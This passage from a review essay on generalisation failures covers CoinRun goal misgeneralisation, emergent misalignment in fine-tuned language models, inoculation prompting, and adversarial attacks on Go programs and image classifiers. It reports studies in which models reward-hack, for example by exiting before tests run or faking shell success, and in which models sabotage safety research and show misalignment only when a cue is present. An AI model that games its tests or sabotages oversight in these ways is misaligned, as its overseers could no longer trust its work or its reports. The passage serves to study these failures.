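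Variety may also fail to help if the informative levels, those where the coin is away from the end, are too rare. Suppose they make up one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, and training might never correct this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends training on regret, the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best reward possible there. Regret is large in those rare levels, so a method that seeks out high regret will train on them more often. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, ordinary randomisation still produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find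 the policy the theory requires. With these methods, the designer does not have to know which levels are informative, but the level generator must be able to produce them.

A different approach is to keep both candidate goals open. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe an algorithm called ACE, which trains on the usual levels and then records the first 50 steps of play in 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. It receives no rewards there. By comparing the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, it constructs two possible rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and reaching the coin. The agent can then pursue the average of the two, or a person can look at a typical image for each and pick the right one. The agent trains further in the new levels on whichever reward results. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000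 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule of always moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The fixed rule shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. ACE did much better than that but still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the comparison does not include an agent trained on randomly placed coins. The evidence is also hard to check, because the algorithm is proprietary and the company that owns it ran the test. ACE needs experience from levels where the coin is not at the end, and a person who can recognise the right image, but nobody has to spot in advance that the coin's position is ambiguous.

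Shah and colleagues discuss the general form of this idea, in which a system keeps every function that fits its training data and asks a human when those functions disagree. If it requires unanimous agreement, it may ask far too often. If it takes a weighted average, its behaviour depends heavily on the prior that sets the weights, so the designer still has to choose an inductive bias.

### A goal or a habit

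A sceptic could object that the word "goal" overstates what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent has no memory of earlier frames, and moving right had always earned a reward in training, so it might only have learned a habit of moving right in response to what is on the screen.

Shah and colleagues answer the objection by using "goal" only to describe what an agent does. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs that task well there without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the behaviour is consistent with an unintended goal and not with the intended one. The model must also be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform that task well.

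Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, which asks whether a goal explains the agent's path τ better than a fixed rule does. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

A "device" is a rule that maps each observation directly to a move, and η is the weight that each reward or rule receives in advance. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The researchers tried this test on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that went straight to the goal's old position, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

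However, a script produced these paths, and the researchers did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent. The devices could observe only the type of square directly ahead, so the test ruled out only very simple habits. An agent that receives the whole screen could have much more complex habits. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in complex environments.

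The researchers also tested the CoinRun agent's two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "reach the wall". That description is more precise, but it arguably supports the sceptic's view, because always moving in one direction is close to what people ordinarily mean by a habit.

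Brown and Young provide better evidence of something like a preference. They gave their agents every pairing of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training, and used each agent's choices to fit a score for each object. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents chose consistently in situations that training had not prepared them for, although habit could also produce consistent choices.

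Whichever word we use, we would expect the CoinRun agent to miss the coin. The difference between them matters more for systems that can plan, since a planner can look for new means when the usual ones fail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun in an argument about such systems to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. CoinRun supports that point well but gives no evidence about how a planner would pursue a wrong goal.

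### Several rounds of training, and language models

Modern systems usually go through several rounds of training, and Brown and Young found that earlier rounds shape which goal an agent learns later. When they trained agents on one object and then another, the agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and blocked learning of the new feature. For example, an agent trained to reach a red object and then a red cross came to favour red more strongly, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first round therefore acted as an inductive bias on the second. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, and each training sequence had only one random seed, a real weakness given how much seeds changed the results of Ramanauskas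 and Şimşek.

Similar failures can occur in language models. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave a large model ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they then asked it to work out 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced a much starker failure. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because training had selected Alice. The same pattern appeared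 in larger models, up to 27 billion weights. Barzdukas and colleagues planted both behaviours themselves and do not expect natural failures to look much like this one.

It is much less clear how often goal misgeneralisation arises when nobody sets it up. Shah and colleagues say we can learn little about this from many of their examples, because they designed them to show the effect. They suggest taking features that stay fixed during training, varying each one afterwards and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. The 2026 maze and language-model experiments do not provide such a count, because the researchers chose the ambiguities in advance.

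## Language models that change broadly after narrow training

Barzdukas and colleagues had to add Alice and Bob to their model before reinforcement learning could select one of them. A large language model acquires many characters from pretraining without anyone adding them deliberately. It learns to predict the next word in text from the web, and that text contains doctors, swindlers, teachers and film villains, each with habits that tend to go together. A speaker who has just recommended a fraud, for example, is more likely than most to lie in the next paragraph. When a developer later fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples, these associations influence how it generalises from those examples. They act like a person's background knowledge, but nobody selected them or wrote them down.

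### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user did not ask for and the assistant does not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals, because the model can still refuse openly harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out.

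The training examples fit both the rule "put flaws in code" and the rule "work against the user". Both rules produce the same code, but only the second affects how the model answers a question about money. As in CoinRun, inductive bias determines which rule the model learns.

The usual test asks the model eight open-ended questions many times, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Many studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between studies. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, fine-tuned the open model Olmo-32B on the insecure code. Its average misalignment over a broader set of tests rose by only about 4 percentage points, and its answers to the original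 questions hardly changed. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models with 14 billion weights on narrow sets of bad advice, and 40% of the models' answers were misaligned.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. It also criticises reporting a single rate of misalignment. The rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour, such as deception.

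Harmless training examples can also cause broad changes. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* (2026) reports a test in which 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) from a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences were misaligned. An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after fine-tuning on explicitly malicious code.

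### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues included two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and the models did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The other kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version also showed no broad misalignment on the ordinary test. Changing only the stated reason for the code therefore changed how the models generalised.

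Betley and colleagues suggested that the class explains the assistant's behaviour without any need for malice. Some invented numbers show how much work a reason can do. Suppose an answer could come from a helpful assistant or a malicious one. Asked for ordinary code, the malicious one inserts a flaw half the time and the helpful one does so by accident once in a hundred times. By Bayes' rule, a flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by

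P(flaw | malicious) / P(flaw | helpful) = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

If a teacher asks for a flawed example, both assistants supply one, say 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, so the answer is not evidence for or against malice. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, but it generally changes the weights more when the model assigns an answer a low probability, and flawed code is more probable after a request for it. The argument also assumes that the model learned what security teachers do during pretraining.

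Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and seven random seeds, and added a second test that presented the usual questions as material for a class. The GPT-4.1 models still gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers to the class versions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. In GPT-4.1, the stated reason had therefore confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data instead of preventing it.

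### Is there a villain in the model?

The best-known explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They reproduced the effect with insecure code and bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features, drawn here from a set of 2.1 million. They trained it on activations from pretraining text because they expected the important features to form during pretraining.

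The researchers compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Then they "steered" the model with each one, adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on speech by morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

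On this account, the model already represents a character who gives bad advice, and training strengthens that character because doing so makes the bad answers more probable. This also strengthens everything else that pretraining associated with the character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature produced up to 62% misaligned answers.

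*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists, which addresses the possible objection that such features only describe a model that is already misaligned.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model received earlier. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against erosion as the main cause. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning, however, safety training did seem to help, since models without it became substantially more misaligned.

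Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject talk of an evil persona and treat the effect as ordinary generalisation from nearby examples. They ran the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts from real users. For each test prompt they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(a, c),

where a is the model's activation on the test prompt, c is its average activation on the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. After fine-tuning, they scored how evil the answers were. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the nearest prompts always drew the worst answers. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and picked the best layer of each model, so distance probably predicts single answers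 less well than this figure suggests.

They also changed the format of datasets without changing the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the advice. Code formats produced about half as much misalignment as advice formats. They also tested an earlier claim that different datasets push a model in the same internal direction. Removing the direction found with medical advice lowered the medical model's misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found with insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

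This is strong evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but weaker evidence against the idea that the model adopts a character. Li and colleagues note that a model instructed to be evil shows no consistent link between evil and distance, unlike a fine-tuned one. But an instruction that covers every prompt is unlikely to produce such a link. A model might also adopt a bad character more readily in settings that resemble its training, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

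Distance is more useful for forecasting than the persona account because anyone can calculate it before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. But distance can only indicate where misalignment will appear if it occurs. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same user requests, so distances from those requests are the same for both, even though only the insecure dataset causes misalignment. Distance also failed to predict how answers changed when the experimenters added a random token to a prompt. A direction fitted to the misaligned model's scores did better, but it can't be fitted until that model has been trained.

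### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

The researchers in these experiments wrote the bad examples on purpose. Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to ordinary development, in which a model learns to cheat by itself. They used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training, rewarding the model when its code passed automatic tests. They chose tasks with loopholes and told the model about some of them, either in its instructions or in synthetic documents added to its earlier training. One trick was to end the program before any test had run. Such cheating is known as reward hacking.

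*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how the model, after learning to cheat, also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was adding a line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated just as before, but the cheating no longer led to broader misalignment.

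This technique, inoculation prompting, deliberately introduces a bias by adding a sentence to the prompt. The tasks and rewards stay the same, but the sentence gives an innocent reason for the behaviour they encourage, as the security class did. Jose and Stastny reproduced the result on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect so that honest solutions failed. In an added line, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. In five runs, models that learned to cheat without the line scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the line had scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

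Tan and colleagues studied the same idea in fine-tuning on fixed examples. In one test, every answer in the data was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained a model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and then removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often in capitals. When they trained on insecure code, adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo about writing code, worded much like an effective prompt but with no mention of errors, did not. Their explanation, much like the Bayes calculation, is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change everywhere.

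They also showed that whether a prompt's wording works as an inoculation depends on what the model already knows. They taught a small model to answer in capitals under one invented name and in Spanish under another. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association.

An instruction appears in every training example, which is inconvenient if someone else will do the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to build the same assumption into the model beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. When questioned, the model approved of reward hacking, and it defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no inoculation. Documents that linked cheating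 to particular ethical views, which the model had not previously connected, did influence what it became. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add an association but cannot easily override one established in pretraining.

### When cheating does not spread

Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have been much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, used four open models. The models learned to cheat reliably when the instructions described the loopholes, but they did not reliably become misaligned. One small model trained on synthetic documents had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over several tests, mostly because it framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one scenario. Its rate was only 2.5% on the questions from Betley and colleagues. Inoculation had no clear benefit, although they trained only one model with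 each wording.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no broad misalignment. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on many kinds of programming tasks and left them to discover loopholes. One model replaced the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. On the six tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored about zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Even telling a model during training that cheating was "profoundly unsafe" while still rewarding it for cheating made no difference.

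The models are probably not the explanation, since both became misaligned after fine-tuning on fixed bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model that learns many different tricks may learn them as separate techniques instead of forming a single identity as a cheat. If so, the effect depends as much on how training presents the cheating as on the cheating itself. They also suspect that synthetic documents prepare a model to treat reward hacking as one trait with a bad reputation. They could not rule out that their training was too short or too narrow.

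### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Other remedies also looked successful at first. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to be enough to realign the model, which then resisted further bad examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

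Dubiński and colleagues tested remedies with prompts that shared some feature with the bad data. For insecure code, one such prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user felt bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user felt bored on a road trip.

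| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Further harmless training therefore removed most of the problem, while mixing harmless data with the bad mainly hid it.

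Inoculation has the same weakness. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" line, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In a separate test, the training examples matched facts from Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, and used a distinctive format. When asked their name in this format, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most models trained with it almost never made the claim when given no instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the inoculating one. Some also made the claim when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, so the words had become a trigger partly regardless of their meaning.

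The weakness may be smaller in the kind of training Anthropic used, where a model learns from its own outputs. After GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included the original inoculation line, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. None were misaligned when the prompt included instructions that only resembled the line. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the weakness.

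Newer variants of inoculation try to control what triggers the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculating line only to examples that show the trait, and gives the clean examples neutral or contradictory instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties misbehaviour to an invented token before the later training begins. This could limit the misbehaviour to contexts containing the token, but in an environment with two kinds of task, misalignment became tied to the ordinary instruction format instead.

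### Forecasting what a dataset will do

Before fine-tuning on a dataset, a developer can now make a reasonable guess about which prompts are most likely to lead to misaligned answers. It is far harder to predict whether the dataset will cause misalignment, and how much. Few people would have expected unpopular tastes in music to cause it, and answer length or a change from prose to code can alter the result as much as the subject does. Even the amount of bad data is an unreliable guide. In the mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, models gave fewer misaligned answers to some questions as the share of insecure code rose.

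Researchers are trying to predict from the data alone how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a language model read a dataset and list the behaviour it would expect after fine-tuning, including on unrelated prompts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) compares its own prediction method with keyword searches and a language model's judgement, using training examples that look unrelated to the bias they instil. Tools that predict how well fine-tuning will work cannot replace these forecasts. *TuneAhead* (2026) presents one such tool and warns that it does not assess safety. The inductive bias probe would not replace them either, because it needs a list of true states, and nobody has one for a model's character.

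For now, a trial run is more informative than any forecast. Wang and colleagues found that activity in the toxic persona feature rose clearly when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model scored 0% on their misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. However, they already knew what behaviour to look for, and a feature chosen for one kind of misalignment may miss another. An easier precaution is to put the safety questions in the same format as the training data. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code passed the standard questions, but 25% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them as Python strings.

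## Beating a Go program in positions its training did not cover

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training can still choose its inputs and look for ones on which its assumptions fail. The board game Go is well suited to studying such attacks because its rules determine who has won, so a program that loses has clearly made a mistake.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

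The best programs are far stronger than any human in normal play. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by two games to one with a head start of two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

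### What a program meets when it plays itself

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore promising sequences of moves. The number of search steps, called visits, measures how much the program searches. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search results and its estimates match who won. The improved network plays the next games.

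The training distribution therefore consists of positions that two copies of the same program reach when both are trying to win. If neither copy steers towards some kind of position, the network sees almost no examples of it, and mistakes there add almost nothing to the training loss. Positions where a large group of stones forms a closed ring are one example. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

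Developers can correct a gap they know about. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that novices learn. KataGo's network has a deliberate bias for ladders, an extra input that marks stones open to capture in one, but it had nothing comparable for rings.

### An opponent trained against one program

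Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then ones that searched more.

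The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The researchers added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program. This produced a different attacker, for about 14% of KataGo's training computation, which also beat the unpatched version:

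| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. It isn't a better Go player than KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

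The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the general pattern. KataGo forms a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

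The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these low rates are surprising for a player that amateurs can beat, especially since its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. Wu examined test positions by hand and found that both programs and a third, MiniGo, also badly misjudged rings.

A person can also use the method. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. The weakness may well persist in current programs, though the evidence for this is a champion's claim rather than a test. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke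 Jie claimed on a livestream that people can beat top programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way, even when giving them nine stones, according to the news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mainly passes information between neighbouring points on the board. To judge whether a long group is safe, the network has to pass a count of liberties along the stones. A simple method would be for each stone to add its own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other. This counts every liberty once if the group forms a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the count returns to where it started and adds the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might appear to have twelve after two laps, and so seem too safe to need defending.

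Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly right. His main evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the attacker's inner group stays surrounded. In the activations that Wang and colleagues examined, a few channels of one layer also differed sharply between positions with and without a ring. This is consistent with Wu's account but doesn't establish what the network computes.

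On this account, the network could have learned at least two ways of counting, which agree in more than 99.9% of games. The correct one is more complicated and would use more of the network's capacity, so the network learned the simpler one. Similarly, CoinRun agents could keep ignoring the coin if only one level in a thousand penalised them for it. Nobody chose the simpler method or wrote it down. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

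### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the weakness could be removed. They judged each defence by training new attackers against the defended program, because a program that stops the old attacker may have learned to counter only that attacker.

| Defence | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
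|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
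| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute behind the study.

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings of stones. The original attacker stopped winning, but further training raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. Its strategy changed only slightly, and the training used 8% as much computation as the defence. In February 2024 the developers added positions from two newer attackers, and Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that beat the resulting network.

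The "gift" attacker exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The weakness depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's estimates in these positions do not change when he switches to another version of the rule. The rule almost never affects which move is right, and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but it has not learned to use that input here.

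For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it had practised on, and also beat all the earlier ones. It still often lost to new attackers that used other kinds of ring. People find these rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but what the network learned from one kind did not transfer smoothly to the next. The defence did have some effect, as the separate attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched more, and further training did not raise it.

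The third defence tested Wu's idea about convolution. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point can exchange information with any other in a single layer. They trained it entirely on self-play games and estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had not trained against a transformer. The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

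This does little to weaken the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of data. He now stresses that fights involving rings vary enormously and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is a cause, because playing an opponent that reasons the same way leads to little exploration.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and trained it on a million human games. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.91% for the hybrid and 70.44% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. But nobody trained a new attacker against the hybrid, and the defended versions of KataGo had also done well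 against the original attacker.

### Images that change label but not appearance

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker can change the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network confidently gives it another label. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Separately trained networks often mislabel the same altered image, just as the Go attack worked on other programs.

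For years many researchers regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the networks, caused by too little data or by the sheer number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

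E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

so that on average it points towards the correct label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A made-up case shows how a feature can be accurate but fragile. Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Each value is on average 0.01 above some baseline in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, and the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. No person would notice this difference, but a classifier that adds up all the differences from the baseline is right with probability Φ(√3,072 × 0.01 / 0.2), or about 99.7%. If an attacker lowers every value in a cat picture by 0.02, the average difference is reversed and the classifier is wrong about 99.7%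 of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues used a relabelling experiment to find out whether real photographs contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on a set of labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, pick a target label t at random. Search for a small change, no larger than a fixed limit, that makes the network answer t.
3. Label the altered photograph t. To a person, most of the new dataset looks mislabelled, with a dog marked as a cat and a ship marked as a frog.
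4. Train a new network from scratch on this dataset alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The second network did well, whereas it would have learned nothing useful if the alterations were just noise that happened to confuse the first. In a harder version, the researchers gave all the altered images in each class the label of one fixed other class, for example labelling every altered dog as a cat. The visible content then always matched the same wrong label, so a network that relied on it would call ordinary dogs cats.

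| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The networks had learned to recognise real dogs from pictures in which no person could see a dog. The experiment may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled data, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from it.

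On this view, the network does what it was trained to do. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label and does not favour the ears and tails that people rely on. The usual remedy, adversarial training, minimises the error on the worst allowed change to each image instead of on the image itself. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior on which features the network may use. This prior is a deliberate bias, based on the knowledge that an invisible change does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat.

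### Where the explanation stands

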